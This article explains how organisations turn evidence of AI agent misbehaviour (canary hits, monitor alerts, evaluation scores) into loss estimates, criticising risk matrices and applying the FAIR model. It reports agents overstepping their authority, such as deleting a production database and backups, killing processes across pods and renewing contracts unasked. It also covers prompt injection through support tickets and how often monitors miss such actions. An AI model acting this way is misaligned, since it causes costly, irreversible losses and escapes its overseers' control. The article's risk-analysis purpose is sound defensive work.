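# Turning evidence of AI agent misbehaviour into loss estimates for an organisation

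## What organisations observe and what a risk estimate requires

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, such as running code, editing records, sending messages and making payments. Organisations that use agents collect a lot of technical evidence about how the agents misbehave. Boards, risk officers and insurers need to know how often agents will cause losses and how large those losses will be. Quantitative risk analysis is the set of methods for turning the technical evidence into an estimate of these losses, usually in money per year. This is hard to do for agents because they change every few months and records of what their failures cost are still scarce.

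### An agent at work

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, compares three ways of processing an invoice. An employee checks the invoice against the purchase order and, if something looks odd, asks a colleague. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when the invoice falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and the correspondence around it, then chooses which of its tools to use. If the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse, which would hold up the invoices, the agent may try to renew it. The renewal could pass every technical check, because the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the payment limit, even though nobody gave the agent authority to commit the company to a new contract.

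A run is one complete task of this kind. Much agent misbehaviour resembles the subscription case, in that there is no attacker and the agent does more than its task calls for. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples, including an agent that deleted shared branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and one that tried to make structural changes to a production database, the live database a business relies on to operate.

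In April 2026, a similar incident caused serious damage. A coding agent at PocketOS, a rental management platform, deleted the company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds, and a 30-hour outage followed, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the backups were lost because the hosting provider's interface wiped them after the main database.

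### Canary hits, monitor alerts and evaluation scores

Few organisations have a PocketOS in their own records. What they have is mostly evidence of three lesser kinds.

A canary is a decoy file, credential or other resource with no legitimate use. A security team plants it so that any access raises an alert. Each recorded access is a canary hit. Vendors now sell canaries for catching a company's own agents as well as outside attackers. Tracebit's *AI Agent Detection* is one example.

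A monitor is software, often itself a language model, that reviews an agent's actions and flags or blocks any that look dangerous. Some monitors review logs after the agent has acted, while the one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks risky actions before they run.

An evaluation, or eval, is a set of test tasks on which engineers score an agent's behaviour before or outside real use. The score is typically a percentage. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), for instance, coding agents completed over 95.1% of the tasks on average, but only 37.0% without causing unintended harm.

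### Risk as a chain from exposure to magnitude

The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, an industry standard that underlies the FAIR model of risk, defines risk as "the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss". Applying this definition requires specifying a period and who bears the loss. Common claims such as "the agent could delete the customer database" do not meet the definition, because they state only that a loss is possible. That claim is true of almost any agent with the right credentials, and a board needs probabilities to rank risks or budget for them.

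A risk estimate is easier to build in steps, starting with exposure, which is the number of opportunities for a loss in a period, such as runs with write access per year. Insurers usually approximate exposure by a company's size or revenue. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) call these proxies crude, because a firm that occasionally summarises documents with an agent has little in common with one that runs fleets of customer-service agents. They prefer to count actual use.

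In some of those opportunities a threat event occurs, that is, an action against an asset that could cause loss, whether or not it does. The Open Group's example is a technician who trips over a power cord in a data centre. Tripping is the threat event. It becomes a loss event, one that damages an asset and costs the organisation something, only if the plug comes out (or the technician gets hurt). The probability that a threat event becomes a loss event is the susceptibility, and it depends largely on the controls in the way. Loss magnitude is the cost of one loss event. Multiplying along the chain gives

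loss event frequency = exposure × probability of a threat event per opportunity × susceptibility

expected annual loss = loss event frequency × average loss magnitude

Suppose the invoice agent handles 50,000 invoices a year and attempts an unauthorised payment on one in 5,000, which makes ten threat events a year. An approval step stops nine of the ten, so the susceptibility is 0.1 and the loss event frequency is one a year. If the average unauthorised payment costs $8,000, the expected annual loss is $8,000.

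The PocketOS incident fits the same scheme. The exposure was every run in which the agent could reach a credential able to delete production data, and the threat event was the delete command. Any controls in place did not stop it. Backups normally reduce the magnitude of such a loss, but here they were deleted too.

### Why none of the signals is a loss frequency

A company loses nothing when an agent opens a decoy, or canary. A canary hit is at most evidence that the agent tries to access things outside its task. This helps in estimating the frequency of threat events, but the count needs correcting first because legitimate scans also touch canaries and one run can touch several. An absence of hits is also hard to interpret. *Honeypots for AI Agents* points out that canaries catch an agent only where somebody has planted them, and that an agent working from a non-standard file path may never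 come near one.

Monitor alerts are closer to real assets, but a blocked action is still a threat event without a loss. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a session in which an agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. The monitor flagged the commands before they ran, and the jobs survived. OpenAI's guide recommends that companies log both the attempted action and its material effect, because without a record of the effect, nobody can tell a blocked attempt from completed damage.

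A count of monitor alerts also includes some harmless actions and omits some dangerous ones. In Anthropic's own tests, the full system blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 overeager actions taken from real sessions. Among sessions that a safety system had already flagged for review, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those where users approved each action by hand, and in 2.4% of those with the automatic monitor. An estimate of yearly frequency requires the share among all sessions, which can't be calculated from these percentages alone.

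Evaluation results depend on the tasks chosen. *VeriHarm-Bench* uses tasks designed to bring out harm, so its 63% figure does not mean that 63% of a company's coding tasks will end in damage. Small design choices can also change the results greatly. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, and counted how often it went beyond them. The rate was 0.0% when the prompt spelled out what the agent was allowed to touch, and 17.1% when they deleted that passage and changed nothing else. With the same underlying model, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the agent product built around it. Tests are also short. The runs in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) stopped after five minutes or 35 turns, so they may miss failures that build up over days.

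Trout and colleagues are more hopeful about evaluations. They note that testing a system under its expected working conditions produces something structurally similar to an actuarial table, and that the tests measure the current system, whereas claims history describes systems that are already out of date. That seems right, but the usefulness of the tests depends on how closely their conditions match the company's own. One passage of the prompt changed a score by 17 percentage points, which suggests that the match has to be close.

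Even a perfectly realistic score would not measure financial loss. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that a pass or fail mark does not show the value of the assets the agent can reach. The same write action can be harmless in one deployment, costly at a software company and catastrophic in financial operations.

A company cannot currently take a loss frequency from public records. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of agent-related events and separates real harm from weaknesses that researchers had only demonstrated. Of the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, 81 (24%) involved real harm. This share mostly reflects what people choose to publish, since it rises to 40% when the ten largest sources are left out. Nobody knows the total number of agent runs from which these incidents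 came, so the records cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

### Rates, distributions, intervals and tails

The quantities in the chain are uncertain, and a few terms from statistics are necessary to express that.

A rate is a number of events per unit of time. The invoice agent's rate of one loss event a year is an average. If the losses occur independently, a given year has about a 37% chance of no losses and about an 8% chance of three or more. A rate of 0.05 a year means one event in twenty years on average, or roughly a 5% chance of an event in any given year.

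A probability distribution gives the values a quantity might take and how likely each is. Analysts often condense it into a 90% interval, a range that they believe has a 90% chance of containing the true value, with a 5% chance that the value is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. Nobody would know that the invoice agent's rate is exactly one a year, so an analyst might put it between 0.2 and 4. Wide ranges like this are normal. In its standard, the Open Group gives the example of a 10% to 20% probability that an earthquake damages a data centre, with damage between $1,000 and $5,000,000. It also warns against models whose results look more precise than their inputs.

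The mean of a distribution is its average, weighted by probability. The tail consists of the rare, very large values. Suppose that 99 of every 100 unauthorised payments cost $3,000 and the remaining one costs $500,000. The mean is then about $8,000, and the one large payment accounts for more than 60% of it. Now suppose the company has recorded twenty such losses. There is an 82% chance that all twenty were small, in which case the company would calculate an average of $3,000 and have no record of a large loss. The Open Group similarly describes most losses from information systems as small, with a remote chance of a large one.

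### A running example (hypothetical)

A hypothetical company uses an agent to maintain its databases. In one run out of ten, the agent has write access to production, so it can change or delete live data. The company has planted canaries in its systems, has tested the agent on a set of tasks, and has six months of records.

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Runs per year | 200,000, one in ten with write access to production |
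| Runs in the six months on record | 100,000, of which 10,000 with write access |
| Canary hits in the six months | 12 |
| Source of the hits | 4 from an authorised inventory scan; 8 from 5 separate runs |
| Unauthorised destructive actions in testing | 3 in 1,000 tasks |
| Production losses | None |

One could summarise this record alarmingly, as a dozen decoy alerts and three destructive actions, or reassuringly, as 100,000 runs with no loss. The reassuring summary counts too many runs, since only the 10,000 with write access could change production data directly.

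### The decisions that an estimate serves

The company's directors have to decide whether to run the agent and whether to give it write access. Xu and colleagues consider automation acceptable when its expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the risk that remains. An agent that saves a great deal of labour can therefore be worth running even though it will sometimes cause losses.

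Which controls to buy depends on which part of the chain each one affects. Removing write access from runs that do not need it lowers exposure. Requiring human approval before destructive commands lowers susceptibility, and keeping backups that the agent cannot access with its credentials lowers the magnitude of a loss. A control pays for itself if the losses it prevents exceed its cost, including the cost of delaying harmless runs, which are nearly all runs.

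Some risk will remain. The company can retain it or pay an insurer to take part of it, if it can find one willing to, as some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses from their policies. A company that retains the risk can usually budget for losses near the mean, but one very large loss could exceed what it is able to pay. To choose a deductible (the part of a loss the company bears itself) and a limit (the most the insurer will pay), the directors need to know how likely the year's losses are to exceed each of those amounts, which they cannot work out from the mean alone.

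These decisions do not necessarily require a narrow estimate. If the expected losses from write access outweigh its benefits even at the low end of the 90% interval, the directors can withdraw it now, since another six months of measurement would cost money without changing their decision.

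## Why high, medium and low ratings mislead

Many organisations rate their risks high, medium or low instead of estimating a loss in money. The ratings usually come from a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and consequence on the other. Each axis typically has between three and eight bands, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*. A risk manager chooses a band on each axis and finds the cell where the two meet. The cell's colour gives the rating, with green for low, yellow for medium and red for high.

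Bands such as "minor", "major" and "catastrophic" form an ordinal scale, which ranks losses but doesn't show how much worse one is than another. A major loss could be twice as bad as a minor one or a thousand times as bad.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that national and international standards had encouraged many organisations to adopt matrices. Matrices are appealing because they require little data and people from different departments can fill one in together in an afternoon. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), as quoted by Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (2015), credits matrices with ease of use and rapid ranking. ISO also warns that ratings vary significantly between raters and cannot be added up. If twenty teams in a company each run an agent with a low rating, the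 company can't tell from the ratings whether its total risk is low.

### Very different losses with the same rating

When a risk matrix rates two risks as high, it doesn't show which is larger. Cox calls this poor resolution. According to Cox's analysis, a typical matrix may clearly and correctly show which hazard is larger in less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs.

Risks with the same rating can also differ greatly in size, which Cox calls range compression. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of work by the petroleum researchers Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, gives the example of a matrix whose top loss band starts at $20 million. That band includes both a $20 million loss and a $50 billion loss, which is roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo oil blowout.

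The hypothetical company with the database agent has had no production losses in six months, so its risk officer might rate the loss of the production database "unlikely" and "catastrophic". Suppose "unlikely" means between once in five years and once in a hundred years, and "catastrophic" means at least $1 million. Even if each event cost exactly $1 million, the expected annual loss could be anywhere from $10,000 to $200,000. A control that cut the frequency from once in six years to once in ninety would leave the rating unchanged, so the directors could not use the matrix to decide what the control is worth.

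In practice, most ratings fall in an even smaller part of the grid. Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, cites Douglas Hubbard's finding that 75% of the scores in information-technology projects were 3 or 4. Talbot, a security risk consultant who defends matrices, thinks this reflects reality, because an organisation that faced frequent catastrophes would not last long and few people record rare, trivial risks. That is plausible, but it doesn't help anyone rank the risks in the middle. Scores for AI risks can bunch in the same way. In *Artificial Intelligence-Related Risks in Interventional Pulmonology*, five language models listed 50 risks of using AI in a branch of lung medicine and scored each for impact and likelihood. All 50 impact scores were between 3 and 5.

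### Reversed rankings and Cox's conditions

A matrix can also put the smaller of two risks in the higher category. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example of Cox's based on a US military safety standard. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency band. The one-ounce spill has negligible severity, so it is rated medium, while the ten-pound spill is rated high. But the first fault spills 52.5 pounds a week in total, compared with ten pounds for the second.

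Cox worked out the conditions a matrix must meet to avoid the worst of these reversals. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains the argument step by step, defining the size of a risk as probability times consequence, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

The minimum condition, weak consistency, is that every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell. This rules out any red cell that shares an edge with a green one. Suppose the shared edge is at a consequence of 0.5, with green on the left and red on the right. A risk with probability 0.95 and consequence 0.49 is green, and its size is about 0.47. A risk with probability 0.55 and consequence 0.51 is red, and its size is about 0.28. The bottom row and the left-hand column can't contain a red cell either, because those bands extend down to zero, and a risk with a probability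 or consequence near zero is very small even if the other value is at its maximum. A matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

No 2×2 risk matrix can satisfy Cox's betweenness condition, which requires that a small increase in probability and consequence not move a risk straight from green to red.

Ideally, risks of equal size would have the same colour. No matrix can fully achieve this, because risks of equal size lie along a curve on the grid, while the cells have horizontal and vertical edges. Cox's condition of consistent colouring therefore applies strictly only to the red and green cells, and allows violations in cells with intermediate colours.

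Only one colouring of a three-colour 3×3 matrix satisfies all of these conditions:

| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High probability** | Green | Yellow | Red |
| **Medium probability** | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| **Low probability** | Green | Green | Green |

Few published matrices seem to comply. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel reviewed 30 papers that recommended and demonstrated matrices in the oil and gas industry, and most of these papers used matrices with inconsistent colours. *A critical review of risk matrices used in water safety planning* (2023) tested twelve templates for drinking-water safety plans from around the world against criteria adapted from earlier research on matrices. Eleven broke at least one.

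Even a matrix that meets Cox's conditions guarantees only that every red risk is larger than every green one. If the axes are cut into equal thirds, a green cell can contain a risk of almost 0.33, while the yellow cell in the centre can contain one of 0.12. The whole bottom row, which holds the least likely events, is also green, so a company that followed the conditions exactly could give a rare, catastrophic agent failure the same colour as a rare, trivial one.

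### Frequent small failures and rare severe ones

Risk matrices do worst when probability and consequence are negatively correlated, meaning that severe events are rarer than mild ones. Cox calls them "worse than useless" for such risks because they can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

The simplest case is a 2×2 matrix that divides both probability and consequence at 0.5. A risk is low if both values are below 0.5, high if both are above, and medium otherwise. Suppose probability always equals 0.75 minus consequence.

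| Consequence | Probability | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | Medium |

A risk on the line is rated low only if its consequence is between 0.25 and 0.5, which puts its probability in the same range. The expected loss is 0.125 at both ends of that range and higher in between. Every other risk on the line is rated medium and has an expected loss of at most 0.125. Every low risk is therefore at least as large as every medium one, so a manager who dealt with the medium risks first would be working in the wrong order.

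The frequency and severity of real risks are often negatively correlated, though they don't fall on a straight line. Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative correlation in many, if not most, situations where people use risk matrices, because risk management has made the most serious events rarer. This probably applies to agents too. Companies tend to let agents do low-stakes work unattended, where small errors can be frequent, and to require approval or limit access for the actions that could do the most damage.

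Suppose an agent causes 40 failures a year that cost $2,000 each, such as altered records that an employee has to restore. Once in 20 years, it also destroys a major system at a cost of $10 million. The small failures cost $80,000 a year and the large one costs an average of $500,000 a year. A 2×2 matrix with thresholds at ten events a year and $100,000 per event rates both as medium, although the expected loss from the rare failure is more than six times as large. A third kind of failure happens eight times a year and costs $90,000 each time. The matrix rates it as low because it falls below both thresholds, but it costs $720,000 a year, more than the other two together.

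The two medium risks also need different treatment, because the company can budget for the small failures but perhaps not for the large one. They are in different cells of the matrix, but a board that sees only the colours can't tell them apart.

### Multiplying ranks

Many risk matrices use numbers, which makes them look more quantitative than they are. *Risk matrix*, an example from New Zealand's transport agency (NZTA), rates likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A rare catastrophe scores 5 (1 × 5), which is lower than the 6 (2 × 3) for an unlikely event with moderate consequences.

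As Krisper explains, an ordinal scale permits only comparisons of order. Multiplication requires a ratio scale, such as dollars or probabilities, on which 4 is twice 2. The ranks on a matrix are labels, and any other numbers in the same order would be equally valid. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues note in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (2021) that each likelihood band in the UK's National Risk Register is five times as probable as the one below it. If both axes worked this way, the five ranks would stand for values of 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The rare catastrophe (ranks 1 and 5) would then come to 1 × 625 = 625, and the unlikely moderate event (ranks 2 and 3) to 5 × 25 = 125. The catastrophe would be five times as large a risk, even though multiplying the ranks gives it the lower score, 5 against 6.

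Even the direction of the numbering can change how risks rank. Five of the 30 oil and gas papers used scales on which 1 was the worst. On the usual scales, where 5 is the worst, a rare catastrophe (1 × 5 = 5) ranks below a possible event with moderate consequences (3 × 3 = 9). With the numbering reversed, the catastrophe still scores 5 (5 × 1) and the moderate event still scores 9, but a low score is now bad, so the catastrophe ranks first.

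Adding the ranks works better if every step on both axes multiplies the quantity by the same known factor. The sums then give the same order as multiplying the quantities themselves, because the ranks behave like logarithms. But someone has to put real probabilities and amounts on the bands first, which makes them rough measurements rather than just an order. The FAIR Institute's *Bridging the Gap Between Cyber and Enterprise Risk* (2025) objected to draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST that appeared to class scoring methods as quantitative. The institute is not neutral, since it promotes FAIR, the main proposed replacement for matrices, but the arithmetic supports its objection.

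### Tests on real risks and real users

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on infections from blood transfusions. They took the frequencies of twelve infections, mostly among blood donors, from Canadian reports for 1987 to 1996, and gave each infection a severity between 10 and 100,000. They then placed the infections on a matrix using criteria from Britain's National Health Service. Cox's warning applies when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, and here the correlation was strongly negative (−0.81).

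The range compression was severe, with risks in the low category running from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference. Yet among the twelve infections, none rated medium had a lower calculated risk than one rated low. Epstein-Barr virus, for example, was rated medium with a calculated risk of 90. The researchers got reversals only by adding four artificial infections, generated from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated medium with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while TT virus, a real infection with a calculated risk of 3, was rated low. This is fairly weak evidence that reversals are common in practice, and with only twelve infections, none of them in the high categories, it is also weak evidence that they are rare.

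In that study, the researchers assigned the severities themselves. In an organisation, different people assign the ratings and may mean different things by the same words. Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018) cites a study by Budescu and colleagues in which people attached probabilities from 0.43 to 0.99 to the phrase "very likely".

Putting numbers on the bands does not entirely solve this. In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) ran two studies with 363 weather professionals in Southeast Asia. They told participants the numerical probability of an impact and asked them to choose a cell on the World Meteorological Organization's risk matrix. Overall, participants chose a higher likelihood band when the impact was severe, even though the stated probability was the same. In the main study, the effect was significant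 in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines. In the pilot, it had appeared in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. Experience with matrices made no detectable difference.

The forecasters may have had a good reason, since understating the chance of a deadly flood is usually a worse mistake than overstating it. But anyone who reads the likelihood rating as an estimate of probability will be misled, and severity will count twice in the matrix, once on each axis.

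People also have trouble reading matrices that somebody else has filled in. Sutherland and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public, using hypothetical flood risks. In the first, people with a standard matrix could mostly read off the likelihood and impact of a single risk, but they averaged 7.6 out of 18 on questions that asked them to compare risks. People given a short paragraph of text instead averaged 7.2, which was not significantly different. In the second experiment, replacing the labels 1 to 5 with 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 raised the average comparison score from 7.6 to 10.4. Most participants were not risk professionals, so a trained risk officer may do better. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind these experiments, also found that people preferred to move risks from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most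 likely to show this bias.

Individual disasters are weaker evidence that ratings mislead. In a dissertation described by Airmic, a British association of risk managers, Dean Hughes points out that London's risk register rated buildings like Grenfell Tower as medium risk a month before the fire there. But improbable events sometimes happen soon after somebody has correctly called them improbable, so the fire alone does not prove that the rating was wrong.

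### The defence of matrices

*What's right with risk matrices?* (Talbot, 2017) accepts Cox's list of limitations but argues that matrices are still useful. They help a group discuss its risks, sort a long list into what needs attention now and what can wait, and present the result at a glance. Talbot writes that it hardly matters whether a top-ten risk is third or fourth.

For a first sorting, this seems right, provided that the matrix satisfies weak consistency, meaning that its red risks are all larger than its green ones. Vatanpour and colleagues also oppose abandoning matrices entirely, because filling one in can start a valuable discussion. The evidence on how well matrices communicate risk is more mixed. In Sutherland and colleagues' second experiment, people given a standard matrix scored 14.0 out of 24 on the easy and hard questions combined, while people given text scored 12.9, a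 real but small advantage for the matrix.

Talbot also complains that critics choose badly designed matrices, and that hardly anybody uses a 2×2 grid like Cox's. He is partly right, because a 3×3 matrix with Cox's colouring ranks the straight-line case above correctly. However, it can still rank risks in the wrong order when the relationship between probability and consequence is a curve. Take three risks with probabilities of 0.95, 0.4 and 0.3 and consequences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.95. The middle one is yellow with an expected loss of 0.16, while the other two are green with expected losses of 0.285 each. More bands would make such errors smaller. Critics can also find badly designed matrices easily, since eleven out of twelve water-safety templates break the rules.

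Talbot also replies that matrices don't allocate resources. Under ISO's risk management standard, managers evaluate the risks and choose treatments after the analysis, using other information as well. But many organisations attach instructions directly to the colours, so a wrong rating leads to a wrong decision. NZTA's example requires an activity with an extreme score to stop until someone has reduced the risk, and most of the oil and gas companies that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel describe must mitigate every risk in the red area.

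The objection to numerical estimates that applies most to AI agents is that they can seem more precise than they are. Talbot notes that even Monte Carlo models, which simulate many possible outcomes from estimated inputs, need subjective interpretation. With so little data on agents, any estimate will be partly guesswork, and experts tend to make their ranges too narrow. But "unlikely" is also a guess, and an expert who instead writes "between once in ten years and once in a hundred" shows how uncertain the guess is. Colleagues can also check the range later against what happened. If the ranges for two risks largely overlap, the directors can see that nobody knows which is larger, which they couldn't see if the two risks were simply given different colours.

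There is little direct evidence about whether matrices or estimates in money lead to better decisions. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. Talbot replies that researchers have hardly studied the benefits, and that many successful organisations use matrices, though presumably many unsuccessful ones do too. Sutherland and colleagues compared matrices with text, not with estimates in money, so the case for replacing matrices rests more on the mathematics than on any trial.

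A company that wants to keep its matrix can avoid some of these problems by estimating each risk numerically before giving it a colour. Vatanpour and colleagues describe a scheme for drinking water in Alberta, Canada, that assigns numerical values to frequency and consequence and uses their product to place each risk on the matrix. They think this probably prevents worse-than-random rankings, as long as the values are sound.

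## The FAIR model applied to AI agents

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a model for estimating risks in money instead of rating them by colour. It splits each risk into factors, from exposure to loss magnitude, that an analyst can estimate separately. Jack Jones created it for information security, and banks use it to estimate losses from cyberattacks.

The Open Group maintains a version of the model as a standard called Open FAIR, and the FAIR Institute, which Jones chairs, publishes its own. The institute's *Expanding the FAIR Vision* describes the two as "materially identical" except for one term. Open FAIR uses "vulnerability" for what the institute calls "susceptibility". The institute avoids "vulnerability" because security staff also use it for a flaw in software.

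### Defining the loss scenario

A FAIR analysis begins with a loss scenario, a sentence stating who or what acts against which asset, what loss follows and who bears it. FAIR's term for whatever acts against the asset is "threat agent". A threat agent can be a burglar, a storm or a program, so the term does not refer specifically to AI agents.

The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA), Version 2.0.1*, the companion to its taxonomy, distinguishes four types of threat event. In a malicious event, somebody intends harm. In an error, somebody does something unintended, such as typing the wrong command. In a failure, an intended act has unintended consequences. The fourth type is natural events, such as high winds.

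The hypothetical company with the database agent could lose its production data in at least two ways. In the hijacking scenario, which security researchers call prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as a support ticket, and the agent follows them and deletes the data. In the overstepping scenario, the agent deletes the data while trying to finish its task, without any attacker involved.

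Hijacking and overstepping cause the same loss, but The Open Group recommends separate analyses when threats differ greatly in capability, frequency or the route they take. The two also need different controls. For example, a filter that removes suspicious text from support tickets would make hijacking rarer but would not reduce overstepping.

### From contact to loss event

Contact frequency is how often a threat agent comes into contact with the asset in a given period. The Open Group distinguishes random, regular and intentional contact. A cleaning crew that passes a desk at 5:15 every afternoon has regular contact with any cash on it. The database agent's contact with production data is also regular because it occurs in every run with write access.

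Probability of action is the probability that the threat agent acts against the asset once contact occurs. For a tornado that reaches a house, this probability is 1. For a human attacker, it depends on the value the attacker expects from the act, the effort involved and the risk of getting caught.

Susceptibility has two further factors beneath it. Threat capability is the force that a threat agent can apply, in skill, time and resources. Resistance strength is how much of that force the controls can withstand. Both are percentiles of the population of attackers, so a password with a resistance strength at the 80th percentile should hold against 80% of the people who might try to crack it. The factors combine as follows:

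threat event frequency = contact frequency × probability of action

susceptibility = probability that threat capability exceeds resistance strength

loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility

Suppose the database agent reads 2,000 support tickets a year from outsiders, and one in 2,000 contains an instruction to delete data. That makes one threat event a year. The attackers' capability is spread evenly between the 40th and 90th percentiles, and the company's resistance strength lies between the 70th and 80th. An attacker has a 30% chance of exceeding the resistance, so the loss event frequency is 0.3 a year, or about one loss every three years.

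| Factor | Hijacking | Overstepping |
|---|---|---|
| Contact frequency | Texts from outsiders that the agent reads in a year | Runs with write access in a year |
| Probability of action | Share of those texts that contain a malicious instruction | Share of those runs in which the agent issues an unauthorised destructive command |
| Susceptibility | Chance that the agent obeys and no other control stops the command | Chance that no control stops the command |

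The agent's behaviour affects a different FAIR factor in each scenario. Training the agent to ignore instructions in support tickets lowers susceptibility in the hijacking scenario, while training it to keep to its task lowers the probability of action in the overstepping scenario. An analyst therefore needs to know which behaviour an evaluation measured before putting its score into the model.

Loss magnitude also has two parts. Primary loss comes directly from the event, for example when staff cannot work or data must be restored. Secondary loss comes from other people's reactions, such as lawsuits from customers and fines from regulators. Not every event provokes a reaction, so the model includes a probability of secondary loss, confusingly named "secondary loss event frequency".

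average loss per event = average primary loss + probability of secondary loss × average secondary loss

Open FAIR counts unnoticed damage as a threat event, not a loss event. If an agent corrupts customer records for months without anyone noticing, the company's loss event frequency stays at zero until somebody finds out, and a better monitor will raise that frequency by revealing the damage. An analyst should at least ask how much undiscovered damage there could be.

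### Errors without an attacker

FAIR fits hijacking well because there is an attacker with goals and skills. For overstepping, the model's upper levels still apply, but the lower ones mostly do not.

The Open Group counts errors and failures as threats, and the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) includes technological threat agents and accidental actions. But when The Open Group discusses probability of action, its example of an artificially intelligent threat agent is a malicious program, which it treats as an extension of the program's human creators. An agent that misreads an instruction is not carrying out anyone's plan to cause harm, so the value of the act and the risk of getting caught are of little use in estimating how often such errors will happen.

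Comparing capability with resistance is a bigger problem. There is no population of attackers in which to rank the agent, so a percentile has no clear meaning. An agent with a valid credential also doesn't need to overcome any resistance, because the database will accept its delete command as it would an administrator's. And more capability doesn't clearly mean more loss, since a more skilled agent might get around blocked commands more often but might also misread fewer instructions.

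The Open Group also allows analysts to estimate susceptibility as the share of threat events that become loss events. The company can count the agent's unauthorised destructive commands and check how many succeeded. If there have been too few, engineers can issue such commands deliberately in a copy of the system. Analysts can also estimate threat event frequency directly instead of deriving it from contact frequency and probability of action. The FAIR Institute says it is a common misperception that every analysis must go down to the deepest level of the model.

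Comparing an agent's capability with a control's resistance becomes useful again if the agent tries to get around the control, for instance by looking for another credential after being denied access. Testers can then measure how often that particular agent succeeds, though its rank among human hackers is still irrelevant.

### The simulation step by step

Since every factor is uncertain, analysts enter ranges and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values from those ranges thousands of times. Wang, Neil and Fenton, in *A Bayesian Network Approach for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, set out the calculation. For one simulated year, the computer does the following:

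1. It draws a threat event frequency and a susceptibility, and multiplies them to get the average number of loss events a year, λ.
2. It draws the actual number of loss events, N, from a Poisson distribution with mean λ. This distribution gives the chance of each possible count when events occur independently at a steady average rate.
3. It draws a primary loss for each of the N events and adds these up.
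4. It draws a probability of secondary loss, p, and then the number of events with secondary losses, M, from a binomial distribution. This amounts to tossing a weighted coin once for each of the N events.
5. It draws a secondary loss for each of the M events and adds these up.
6. It adds the two totals to get the loss for the year.

If X stands for a primary loss and Y for a secondary one, then

annual loss = (X₁ + … + X_N) + (Y₁ + … + Y_M)

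For the agent that pays invoices, one simulated year might start with a threat event frequency of 12 a year and a susceptibility of 0.15, which gives a λ of 1.8 loss events a year. The Poisson draw might produce two loss events, costing $3,000 and $9,000, with no secondary losses, for a total of $12,000. The next simulated year might have no losses, and another might include a payment of $500,000. After 10,000 simulated years, the share with a total above $100,000 is the estimated probability of losing more than that in a year.

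An analyst who skipped the Poisson draw and multiplied λ by an average cost would get a moderate loss every year. This would hide both the years with no losses and the years with very large ones.

The Open Group lets the analyst choose the distributions and suggests a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, for losses that could be very large. However, according to Wang and colleagues, the Open Group's spreadsheet tool accepts only triangular distributions, which have a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. A triangular distribution never produces a value above its maximum, so an analyst who enters the top of a 90% interval as the maximum leaves the worst 5% of cases out of the simulation.

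### Automation as a factor

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a simpler decomposition for automated systems:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

This is the expected loss from one decision. P(F) is the probability that the system fails, and A is the level of automation, from 0 to 1. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at that level of automation, and E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm. To set A, an analyst scores how much authority the system has, how hard it is for people to override it and how slowly they detect failures, then uses the highest of the three scores.

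For an agent that oversteps, P(F) corresponds roughly to FAIR's probability of action and P(H | F, A) to susceptibility. The decomposition has the advantage that, unlike FAIR's lower levels, it doesn't need an attacker. However, it gives only an average, so a company would still need a simulation to estimate the probability of a very bad year.

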